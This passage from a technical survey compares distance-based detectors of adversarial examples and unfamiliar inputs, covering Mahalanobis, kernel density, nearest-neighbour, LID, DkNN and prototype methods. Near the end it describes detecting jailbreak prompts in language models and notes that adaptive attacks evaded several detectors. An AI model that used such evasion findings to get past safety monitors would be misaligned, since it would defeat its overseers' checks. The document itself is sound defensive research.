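is close to 1 for attacked images and close to 0 for clean ones. In the main test on adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues used 10% of the test images to fit these weights and evaluated the detector on the rest, separately for each attack. The detector had therefore already been given examples of the very attack that it was supposed to catch.

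The plain score needs only clean images and flags whatever lies far from the training data. The combined detector is instead a classifier trained to recognise particular attacks, with distances as its inputs. Its logistic regression can give a layer a negative weight, so that a *small* distance there counts as suspicious. Good results from the combined detector are therefore weak evidence that adversarial examples lie far from the training data.

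### Results from 2018

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, the full detector reached an AUROC of 0.958 against Carlini-Wagner attacks, compared with 0.822 for a rival method based on the geometry of an input's nearest neighbours. The paper's introduction presents the 95.8% as the share of attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate, but the results list it as an AUROC, which is a much weaker claim.

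Lee and colleagues also tested the detector on attacks the defender had not seen, after fitting the weights on FGSM examples alone. The table gives AUROCs for ResNet and for DenseNet, another type of image classifier.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool, weights fitted on DeepFool | DeepFool, weights fitted on FGSM | Carlini-Wagner, weights fitted on Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner, weights fitted on FGSM |
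|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.916 | 0.781 | 0.958 | 0.939 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.918 | 0.910 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.957 | 0.722 | 0.922 | 0.867 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.873 | 0.880 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.862 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 0.951 | 0.935 | 0.970 | 0.970 |

When the detector had not seen DeepFool in training, its AUROC on that attack fell from 0.916 to 0.781 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet and fell even further for the SVHN ResNet. It fell little or not at all for the DenseNets. The benefit of having seen the attack therefore varies from network to network, and a defender can't know in advance how large it will be. Even in this harder test, the detector has some examples of attacks to learn from.

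The order of the attacks fits the two-dimensional example. Lee and colleagues also used the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start. In all six rows, the detector whose weights were fitted on the attack being tested did better against this method and FGSM (at least 0.969) than against DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. But DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner also search for small perturbations, so they may be harder to detect because they change the image less. The stopping point and the size of the change vary together here, so the results do not separate their effects.

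### Sixteen detectors on the same attacks

A test without fitted weights is more informative about distance itself. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) attacked several image classifiers and ran 16 detectors on the resulting adversarial examples. They took the detectors from OpenOOD, a public collection of methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Its plain Mahalanobis score uses only the last hidden layer. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors.

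The table below gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. PGD and FGSM had a budget of 4/255 in the L∞ norm. Masked PGD changes only a randomly placed square of 60 by 60 pixels but can change those pixels by any amount, so people can see the alteration. The relative Mahalanobis score fits one more Gaussian to all classes together and subtracts the distance to its centre from the usual score.

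| Attack | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.9995 | 0.952 | 0.557 | 0.041 |
| Masked PGD | 0.900 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.222 |
| FGSM | 0.529 | 0.733 | 0.684 | 0.705 |
| DeepFool | 0.492 | 0.651 | 0.581 | 0.608 |

The Mahalanobis score separated PGD images from clean ones almost perfectly but was no better than guessing on DeepFool. No method outside the Mahalanobis family did better than 0.557 on PGD, and twelve of the sixteen scored below 0.06, which means they ranked nearly every PGD image as *more* ordinary than the clean images. On DeepFool, none of the sixteen scored above 0.66.

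The softmax column supports the two-dimensional example. PGD images have higher confidence than clean ones, like the point (9, 0). DeepFool images have somewhat lower confidence, as a point near the boundary would, and softmax confidence detects them better than the Mahalanobis distance does. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the Mahalanobis score's partial success to its use of the covariance, which would correspond to a sideways step like the one to (0, 1), so both effects may contribute.

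Where an attack stops explains at most part of how well the Mahalanobis score detects it. FGSM takes one full step regardless of where the boundary is, yet the score barely detected it on ImageNet. The gap between attacks also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 the score reached 0.842 for PGD and 0.525 for DeepFool, but on CIFAR-10 it reached 0.845 and 0.796.

Results can also differ for the same attack and dataset. On CIFAR-10, Lorenz and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector caught 52% of PGD attacks at a 5% false positive rate, whereas Borji's caught 98%. The gap must come from details of the network, the attack or the fitted detector that the names "Mahalanobis" and "PGD" don't specify.

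### The length of the feature vector

The Gaussian model is often wrong. Müller and Hein (2025) examined it in *Mahalanobis++* because the Mahalanobis score worked very well with some ImageNet networks and badly with others that classified equally well or better. They tested only unfamiliar images, without any attacks, and set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images passed. In one test set, 31% of the unfamiliar images also passed with a network that classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 58% with SwinV2, whose accuracy was 87.1%.

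Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vector, ‖φ(x)‖. If features in a thousand dimensions were Gaussian, their lengths would hardly vary within a class, for the same reason that distances between noise images hardly vary. They confirmed this by sampling features from the fitted Gaussians. The lengths of real SwinV2 features varied widely, both within and between classes. The classes also differed in how much their features spread, so one shared covariance matrix fitted many of them badly.

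As a result, the score partly measured the length of the feature vector. In SwinV2, images with longer feature vectors got higher distance scores, whether or not the images were familiar. When Müller and Hein shortened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images, the detector missed more of them.

A nearly blank image can pass if its activations are all close to zero. In the formula, φ(x) is then also close to zero, and the squared distance to class k is about μₖᵀS⁻¹μₖ, which doesn't depend on the image. Clean images with very long feature vectors can raise the threshold above this value, and every such blank image then counts as ordinary. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with noise and other simple artificial images, and counted a test as failed if at least 10% of the images passed. The Mahalanobis detector failed 10 tests with SwinV2 and 14 with another network.

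The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. With this change, the two networks failed none of the 17 tests. Across 44 ImageNet networks, the average share of unfamiliar images that went undetected fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The change helped all but three of these networks, two of which already had well-behaved feature lengths.

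It is unclear whether this remedy helps detect attacks, and it might make detection worse. In the two-dimensional example, dividing by length turns both (9, 0) and (4, 0) into (1, 0), so an attack that overshoots the second class becomes indistinguishable from the class average. The nearest-neighbour score in Lorenz and colleagues' comparison also discards length, and it did little better than guessing on PGD. If PGD attacks are detectable mainly because their feature vectors are unusually long, Mahalanobis++ would lose that signal. Müller and Hein's experiments do not address this, but it would be easy to test.

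Two variants from 2026 change other parts of the score. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* gives each class its own covariance matrix and excludes outlying images or individual feature values when estimating it. On CIFAR-100, this did worse than the standard Mahalanobis detector against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attacks. Estimating each class's covariance more carefully doesn't help much if adversarial images fall in a region of feature space that clean images also occupy.

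*MahaVar* (2026) uses both the smallest distance to a class mean and how much the distances vary across classes. A familiar input should be much closer to one class than to all the others. In the two-dimensional example, a clean image at (0, 0) has squared distances of 0 and 16, while the midpoint has 4 and 4, so this variant could detect an attack that stops between the two classes. With a thousand classes the effect would be weaker, because only two of the thousand distances would be nearly equal. The method was designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, and how well it detects attacks is an open question.

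### Scanners and stains

Scores that combine several layers have a different weakness, since setting the layer weights can require examples of unfamiliar or attacked images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on medical images, including tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans, again with unfamiliar images and no attacks. The Mahalanobis detector with several weighted layers came first, with an average AUROC of 0.961 on the harder unfamiliar inputs, while the version that uses only the last hidden layer reached 0.786. But Gutbrod and colleagues fitted the layer weights on examples of unfamiliar images, much as Lee and colleagues had fitted theirs on attacks.

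Much of the multi-layer detector's advantage came from picking up differences between scanners. When slides differed from the training data mainly in the scanner used, it scored 0.992 and the last-layer version scored 0.586. It also separated slides almost perfectly when they showed a different cell type from another species and came from a different scanner and institution. When only the cell type changed, its performance dropped sharply. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which vary with the scanner and stain, so these layers are more sensitive to how an image was made than to what it shows. An alarm caused by a change of scanner may be useful to a hospital, but it is not evidence of an attack.

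The fitted weights also transfer poorly. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the best weights differed between sets of unfamiliar images. A defender who fits the weights on one kind of abnormal input may therefore underweight the layers that would reveal another.

Ordinary variation can also make the threshold unreliable. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) used a modified Mahalanobis score to find abnormal tissue, with a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds make sense because Müller and Hein found that some classes spread out more than others. The score missed fewer abnormalities than rival methods, but its false positive rate differed between the validation and test images because the healthy tissue samples contained different amounts of glycogen, a form of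 sugar.

There is less evidence on actual attacks on medical images. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) attacked classifiers for chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the basic iterative method. Their own detector adds weak random noise to an image and flags it if the classifier's output changes a lot. It caught 94.8% of successful attacks on average, with 3.0% false positives. They report that the Mahalanobis detector was less accurate on every network and raised more false alarms, but they give no figures for it. The comparison is also uneven, because the Mahalanobis detector used three layers for two of the networks and only one for the third.

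### Compression that looks like an attack

Deepfake detection provides the clearest case of a harmless change that looks like an attack. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) took 1,002 computer-generated faces and used PGD, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255, to make classifiers mistake them for real ones. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify the altered images. For each of two deepfake classifiers, they fitted one Gaussian to the features of real faces and another to those of generated faces, and scored each image by its distance to the nearer class mean.

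JPEG compression moved real faces farther out in feature space than the attack moved generated ones. They had expected a compressed real photograph to stay close to the other real photographs. When compressed real images served as the ordinary inputs, the AUROC was between 0.010 and 0.182, depending on the classifier and compression strength, so the compressed real image got a more suspicious score than the attacked one in 82% to 99% of random pairs.

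No threshold solves this problem. A threshold low enough to catch most attacks would also flag nearly all the compressed photographs, and one high enough to let the photographs through would miss nearly all the attacks. The comparison is limited because the attacked images were generated faces and the compressed ones were frames from real videos, so the two groups also differed in content. But a deepfake detector has to deal with this same mixture, because many pictures online are JPEG files.

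The confusion also occurs without Mahalanobis distances. Kim and colleagues had first tried a detector that crops an image in several ways and records how the outputs of eight deepfake classifiers change. On images from the competition they had built the system for, this detector wrongly flagged 87% of the most heavily compressed images and 7% of the least compressed.

Following Lee and colleagues, they then combined Mahalanobis distances from five layers by logistic regression. In a pilot with 100 images of each kind, two of the layers on their own separated attacked images from compressed ones perfectly, while another usually ranked them in the wrong order (AUROC 0.193). The combination of all five separated attacked images perfectly from real, generated and compressed ones (AUROC 1.000 in each case).

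The result did not hold in a larger test. Kim and colleagues refitted the Gaussians on the pilot images together with all 24,404 images from the competition, and the combined detector caught none of their own 1,002 attacked images. The average Mahalanobis distance was 6.75 times as large as in the pilot, so the decision rule the logistic regression had learned was no longer valid. The pilot distances may have been so unrepresentative because a few hundred images are very few for estimating a covariance matrix in a feature space of about a thousand dimensions. Kim and colleagues tried five fixes, including rescaling the features and setting a new threshold directly on the distance. The best caught 4.4% of the attacks.

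## Distance to stored training examples

A class average and a covariance matrix describe a class well only if its features are roughly Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on the features of each class and found that none was Gaussian. The alternative is to store the features of the training images and compare each new input with them. This requires no assumption about the shape of the features, but it takes more storage and requires choosing among several ways to turn thousands of distances into one score.

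### Kernel density

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) estimate how densely the training data fill the region around an input. Their detector takes the features φ(x), the predicted class t and the stored features of the training images in that class, Xₜ, and computes

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²).

A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum and one at distance 3σ adds about 0.0001, so K(x) depends almost entirely on nearby images. The distance score is −log K(x). If the bandwidth σ is too small, the density falls to almost nothing between training images, so new clean images look abnormal. If σ is too large, the density estimate smooths over real gaps in the data.

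The score uses only training examples from the predicted class. If an attack causes the network to classify a cat as a dog, the detector measures the density of training dogs around the picture, so the picture can get a low score even if it is still close to the training cats. Feinman and colleagues tracked a few MNIST digits during an attack with the basic iterative method. The density of the true class fell and the density of the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed.

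On CIFAR-10, FGSM lowered the density for 70% of images. The basic iterative method lowered it for 76% when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, and for 99% when it continued for a fixed number of steps. These figures help separate two explanations that Lee and colleagues' results did not separate. The FGSM perturbations were larger than those of the continued attack (an average L2 norm of 2.74 against 2.14) but lowered the density less often, so the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation.

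However, a detector doesn't have the original image for comparison, and a density that has fallen may still be normal for a clean image. Feinman and colleagues' best-known results, AUROCs of 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.926 on MNIST, come from combining the density with a measure of how much the network's output varies when some activations are randomly switched off. They fitted the combination on examples of the same attacks they tested it on. Carlini and Wagner later found that the density detector missed their standard attack on CIFAR-10, and that on MNIST it stopped working once they included the density in the attack.

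### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun and colleagues use a simpler score, which they designed for unfamiliar inputs and did not test on attacks. They divide every feature vector by its length, z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and take the distance to the k-th nearest stored vector:

s(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

The labels play no part. They set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass.

This score also gives an estimate of density. A ball around z that just reaches the k-th neighbour contains k of the n stored points, so the density there is about k/(n·c·rᵈ), where r is the radius, d is the dimension and c is a constant. A large r means a low density. Sun and colleagues proved that thresholding r is equivalent to the best possible decision based on this density estimate if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ordinary ones are rare, though real unfamiliar images may not be spread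 that way.

The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed, averaged over several test sets. Contrastive training teaches a network to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 67.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 87.4% |
| k-th neighbour | 29.2% | 54.7% |
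| Mahalanobis, contrastive training | 16.5% | 63.2% |
| k-th neighbour, contrastive training | 11.1% | 38.5% |

On average, the neighbour score did better than the Mahalanobis score in each pairing, but individual results varied widely. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, for example, the Mahalanobis score missed 9% of house numbers, compared with 28% for the neighbour score.

Skipping the division by length raised the share of missed images on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Ordinary images were then farther from one another because their feature vectors were longer than those of unfamiliar images. Part of the advantage over the Mahalanobis score may come from dividing by length, since Müller and Hein later found that this usually helps the Mahalanobis score too. As with Mahalanobis++, dividing by length may also remove a useful sign of an attack.

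The neighbour score can be only modestly better than softmax confidence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 AUROCs of 0.906 for the neighbour score and 0.880 for softmax confidence on unfamiliar images similar to the training data, and 0.930 and 0.907 on clearly different images. With CIFAR-100, the two performed equally well on the similar images.

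*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a case where the k-th neighbour distance must fail. The score can't change by more than the features move. Training tends to suppress directions that carry no information about the label, so an input can be unfamiliar in such a direction and still have ordinary features. This is less of a problem for detecting attacks, because an attack has to move the features to change the label.

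### How fast the neighbourhood grows

Two inputs can have equally distant neighbours on average and still lie in very different surroundings. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points fill an m-dimensional region evenly, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number of points inside it by 2ᵐ, so the growth rate reveals m. Given the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours in order, they estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as

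LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹.

Suppose one input has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has them at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8. The average distance is 2.5 in both cases, but the LID is 1.7 for the first input and 8.5 for the second. The second input has no close neighbours but several at about the same distance, as a point just outside a cluster would.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID because they leave the low-dimensional surface of the data and have neighbours from more than one class. To save time, the team estimated LID from the 20 nearest neighbours (30 for SVHN) in a random batch of 100 images. With ten classes, the batch has about ten images of each, so even a clean image's 20 neighbours must include other classes. The estimate therefore probably depends a good deal on how much closer an input is to its own class than to the others.

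They computed the LID at every layer and combined the values with a logistic regression fitted on clean, noisy and attacked images. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Kernel density | LID | LID, fitted on FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.649 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Basic iterative method, stopping when the label changes | 0.684 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Basic iterative method, continuing | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
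| Carlini-Wagner | 0.914 | 0.989 | 0.933 |

LID did better on every attack, and it kept most of its advantage when the detector was trained only on FGSM. Some of the improvement may come from using many layers, since Feinman and colleagues' kernel density uses only one. The results also vary with the network. LID reached only 0.822 against Carlini-Wagner in Lee and colleagues' ResNet test. Kernel density reached 0.914 here, but Carlini and Wagner found it useless against their attack on CIFAR-10, perhaps because of a different network or version of the attack.

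Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that reduced the LID at one layer. It failed on at least 95.7% of images, but stronger attacks later got past the detector.

### The trust score

Kernel density uses the label only to select which training images to compare with. The trust score, from *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* by Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), compares two classes directly:

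trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class).

A low score is suspicious. If the network calls a picture a dog, and the picture is at distance 6 from the nearest training dog but 4 from the nearest cat, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. Jiang and colleagues' method can first discard the fraction of each class's training images that are farthest from their tenth nearest neighbour, so that a few odd or mislabelled pictures do not distort the distances.

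They proved that, with enough data, a very low score means the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a very high score means it agrees. The proof assumes that if an input is much closer to the dense part of one class than to the dense part of another, it is more likely to belong to the closer class. Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, so agreeing with it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

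On five small datasets, the trust score identified misclassified inputs better than the classifiers' own confidence did. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 it offered little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result essentially negative. They tested the score on ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Still, unlike a plain distance, the trust score can show that the stored examples support a different label.

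### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks for such disagreement at every layer. An adversarial example starts out as a picture of its true class, but the final layer assigns it to another, so its neighbours must change from one class to the other somewhere in between. The method, DkNN, keeps the trained network unchanged and works as follows.

1. Record the activations of every training image at every layer.
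2. Run the new input x through the network and find its k nearest training images at each layer. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j. This count, α(x, j), is the nonconformity of the label.
4. Make the same count for a calibration set, which consists of labelled images that played no part in training, using each image's correct label.
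5. For each label j, compute the share pⱼ of calibration images whose count is at least α(x, j). Predict the label with the largest pⱼ. That largest value is the credibility of the prediction.

Papernot and McDaniel used 750 calibration images for MNIST and SVHN. If 30 of them show at least as much disagreement as the input does, the input's credibility is 30/750 = 0.04.

For example, take a network with four layers and a handwritten 3 that an attack has turned into an 8. Its 300 neighbours might have these labels:

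| Layer | Labelled 3 | Labelled 8 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 70 | 2 |
| Total | 148 | 137 | 15 |

The nonconformity is 152 for the label 3 and 163 for the label 8. If 30 calibration images have counts of at least 152 and 27 have counts of at least 163, then p₃ = 0.04 and p₈ = 0.036. DkNN correctly predicts 3, but with a credibility of only 0.04. Papernot and McDaniel also define DkNN's confidence as 1 minus the second-largest pⱼ, which is 0.964 here because no other label has much support. They found that confidence was high for most inputs, so credibility is more useful for detection.

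Credibility is an input's rank among the calibration images. If a new image comes from the same source as those images, its count for the correct label is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so flagging every input with a credibility of 0.05 or less gives a false positive rate of at most about 5%. With 750 calibration images, a rate of 0.1% would depend on the single most unusual image, so a security system that needs a rate that low needs a much larger calibration set.

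### What DkNN achieved

DkNN stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's accuracy on clean images and often recovered the correct label on attacked ones. The table shows accuracy before and after adding DkNN. GTSRB is a set of traffic sign images in 43 classes.

| Dataset | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
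| SVHN | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

This ranking of attacks is almost the reverse of the ranking for the Mahalanobis score, which did best on attacks that push inputs deep into the wrong class. The Carlini-Wagner attack moves an input just past the decision boundary, where most of its neighbours still belong to the correct class, so their labels can override the network's prediction. The basic iterative method produces inputs with many more neighbours from the wrong class.

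The evidence for DkNN's credibility score is weaker than it looks because it compares credibility with softmax confidence, and the two scales aren't comparable. An MNIST network gave pictures of letters an average softmax confidence of 33%, while DkNN gave them an average credibility of 6%. For an SVHN network shown CIFAR-10 pictures, the figures were 52% and 15%. But softmax confidence is above 80% for nearly all clean images, whereas credibility is spread over the whole range even for clean images, at least on SVHN.

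Papernot and Frosst's *How to know when machine learning does not know* shows credibilities that peak around 0.2 for traffic signs attacked with the basic iterative method. A credibility of 0.2 means that about a fifth of the calibration images look at least as strange as the input, so a threshold high enough to catch such an attack could wrongly flag up to 20% of ordinary inputs. The original evaluation compares averages and distributions but does not report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, which would have shown how useful the score is.

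Papernot and McDaniel also attacked DkNN itself by making an image's first-layer activations resemble those of another class. The attack changed the prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images, often by visibly altering the digit. Later attacks improved on this one.

The neighbours can also help find labelling errors in data that no one has attacked. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images that DkNN classified with high credibility under a label different from the official one. Several were mislabelled, including a 4 marked as a 9.

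### Disagreement and distance

The two-dimensional example from the Mahalanobis detector shows how disagreement among neighbours' labels differs from distance. The class means were at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The midpoint (2, 0) passed the distance test, but about half of its neighbours belong to each class, so disagreement would reveal it. The point (9, 0) is far from all the data and failed the distance test, yet all its neighbours belong to the second class. Its credibility based on this layer alone would be close to 1, because counting labels ignores how far away the neighbours are.

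In the last layer, neither test detects the point (4, 0), which lies on the average of the wrong class. Only the earlier layers can help detect it, because an attacked image may still have neighbours from its true class there. To avoid detection, an attacker has to change the neighbours at enough layers to make the total across layers look ordinary. This is a stricter requirement than reaching one point in one feature space, but such an attack may still be possible.

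Earlier layers are also noisier. *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) searches only the last hidden layer because earlier ones are larger, mix the classes together and may not capture what a picture shows. Even clean images therefore have neighbours from different classes in early layers. Papernot and McDaniel saw this on traffic signs, where clean images had neighbours from several classes and attacked images had neighbours from even more. The calibration set corrects for the usual amount of disagreement among neighbours, but this makes a small excess harder to notice.

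### Choosing k, the metric and what to store

A single odd training image can decide the score when k is small, while a large k brings in images that don't resemble the input. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which is 1% of a class, but k = 1,000 for ImageNet, where the score is therefore roughly the radius needed to include as many images as a whole class contains. Kernel density has a similar problem with its bandwidth. The best values Ma and colleagues found ranged from 0.26 on CIFAR-10 to 3.79 on MNIST.

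Euclidean and cosine distance give the same ranking once all vectors have length 1, because then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. The cosine version in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) is therefore essentially the same detector as Sun and colleagues'. *Catalyst* (2026) describes a version that averages the k nearest distances between feature vectors without first dividing by their length. Sun and colleagues found that averaging made little difference, but that leaving out the division made a very large one. Results for two detectors called "kNN" may therefore not be comparable.

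*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold using the reference images themselves. This can make the threshold too low, as it can with class averages.

Storing the training examples can take a lot of space. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and their features take up 10.5 gigabytes at 2,048 features per image and four bytes per feature. The class means and covariance matrix of a Mahalanobis detector need about 25 megabytes. However, when Sun and colleagues discarded 99% of the stored images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, the share of missed images rose only from 38.5% to 39.2% with contrastive training. Even with all the images, the search raised the time per image only from 7 to about 10 milliseconds.

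DkNN needs far more storage, because the first layers can have tens of thousands of activations per image. With 20,000 activations per image, one layer takes 4.8 gigabytes for MNIST's 60,000 training images. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar vectors in advance so that the search examines only a few groups. The search is faster but can miss some of the true neighbours.

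### Beyond image classifiers

Researchers have applied these scores to other kinds of model. *SupLID* (2025) uses LID to find unfamiliar objects within a scene, and argues that LID, unlike a plain distance, adapts to regions where the data have different numbers of dimensions. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) tracks LID through the layers of two speech models and compares attacks with harmless changes of the same strength. This comparison matters because a detector that reacts to any disturbance of the sound would raise many false alarms.

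Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply neighbour distance, LID, kernel density and Mahalanobis distance to vision-language models, which place pictures and captions in a shared feature space. They found that clean features in these models vary mainly along a few directions, more so than in an ordinary image classifier. They prove that, under their assumptions, an attack that moves features in the other directions increases their expected distance to a randomly chosen clean example. A larger average distance doesn't guarantee that a particular attack exceeds the threshold, but they report consistently high AUROCs, including against adaptive attacks. They set the detector's decision rule using both clean and attacked examples.

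A method similar to DkNN looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers it has been trained to refuse. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) record how the ranks of a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours change from layer to layer. Harmless prompts stay near other harmless prompts, while jailbreaks tend to start near malicious requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. The detector learns what is normal only from harmless prompts.

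On Llama2-7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks at a 5% false positive rate. It wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, which often cause false positives in other detectors. It caught 85% of jailbreaks from an adaptive attack on Vicuna-7B, but Zhang and colleagues designed that attack themselves, and a different one might evade detection more often. Both models date from 2023.

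## Classifiers that decide by distance to learned prototypes

The detectors discussed so far measure distances in a network trained for another purpose. A prototype classifier learns to predict the class of the nearest prototype, so its training shapes the feature space around those distances. Such a model might both resist attacks and detect unusual inputs, depending largely on how it uses the distances.

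### Prediction by the nearest prototype

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, wanted a classifier that could learn a new class from a handful of examples. The prototype of class k is the average feature vector of the set Sₖ of labelled examples available for it,

cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ),

and the probability of class k is a softmax over negative squared distances:

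p(k | x) = exp(−‖φ(x) − cₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖φ(x) − cⱼ‖²).

To imitate the later task, each training step picks some classes at random, computes their prototypes from a few examples, and adjusts the network so that other examples of those classes land closer to the right prototype. On small ImageNet photographs of classes absent from training, the model picked the right class out of five 49.4% of the time when given one example of each class, and 68.2% when given five.

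Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, learn the prototypes by gradient descent together with the rest of the network. One of their loss functions is margin-based. It is zero only if the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class exceeds the squared distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class by more than a fixed amount. They also add a prototype loss, ‖φ(x) − m‖², where m is the nearest prototype of the correct class. This loss pulls the features φ(x) of each class into a tight cluster.

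Yang and colleagues replaced the softmax layer with learned prototypes without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their best prototype network classified 92.6% of images correctly, against 92.5% for the same network with a softmax layer. The advantage was large when data were scarce, and with 3% of the MNIST training images, the prototype network reached 94.9% and the softmax network 50.8%. Yang and colleagues blame the softmax layer for adversarial examples, but they did not test their networks on any.

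### What normalising throws away

The softmax in Snell and colleagues' formula discards the absolute distances that a distance detector needs. Suppose there are two features and two prototypes, at (0, 0) and (2, 0). The table compares the softmax confidence with an unnormalised kernel score, exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the nearest prototype.

| Features | Squared distances to the two prototypes | Softmax confidence | Kernel score |
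|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 and 5 | 0.982 | 0.37 |
| (0, 10.05) | 101 and 105 | 0.982 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| (−10, 0) | 100 and 144 | Over 0.999999 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| (2, 0.1) | 4.01 and 0.01 | 0.982 | 0.99 |

The first two inputs get the same softmax confidence because, for each input, the squared distances to the two prototypes differ by 4. The second input's kernel score is practically zero. The third input is also far from both prototypes, yet its softmax confidence is higher than the first input's.

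The term ‖φ‖², which grows with distance in every direction, cancels in the softmax, as the corresponding term does in Lee and colleagues' Gaussian model. Snell and colleagues show that the remaining terms form a linear layer with weights 2cₖ and constants −‖cₖ‖². With one prototype per class, a softmax over squared distances is therefore a softmax classifier with this linear layer as its last layer.

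Yang and colleagues measured how much the choice of score matters by training networks on MNIST digits and using CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar inputs. At thresholds where each method accepted about 99.2% of the digits, an ordinary softmax network rejected 25.2% of the photographs. The prototype network rejected 96.3% when it used its normalised probability and 99.99% when it used the distance. Most of the improvement therefore came from the training, and the unnormalised distance caught nearly all the remaining photographs. However, photographs are easy to tell from digits, so these rates are weak evidence about harder cases.

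### Radial basis outputs

A radial basis output keeps the kernel score and never normalises it. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, computes for each class c

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c φ(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)).

Here e_c is the prototype for class c, a vector with n entries, W_c is a matrix that the network learns for that class, and σ sets how fast the score falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, the value used for CIFAR-10, an average squared difference of 0.01 per entry gives a score of 0.61, and one of 0.1 gives 0.007. DUQ predicts the class with the largest K_c and treats the input as unfamiliar if that K_c is small.

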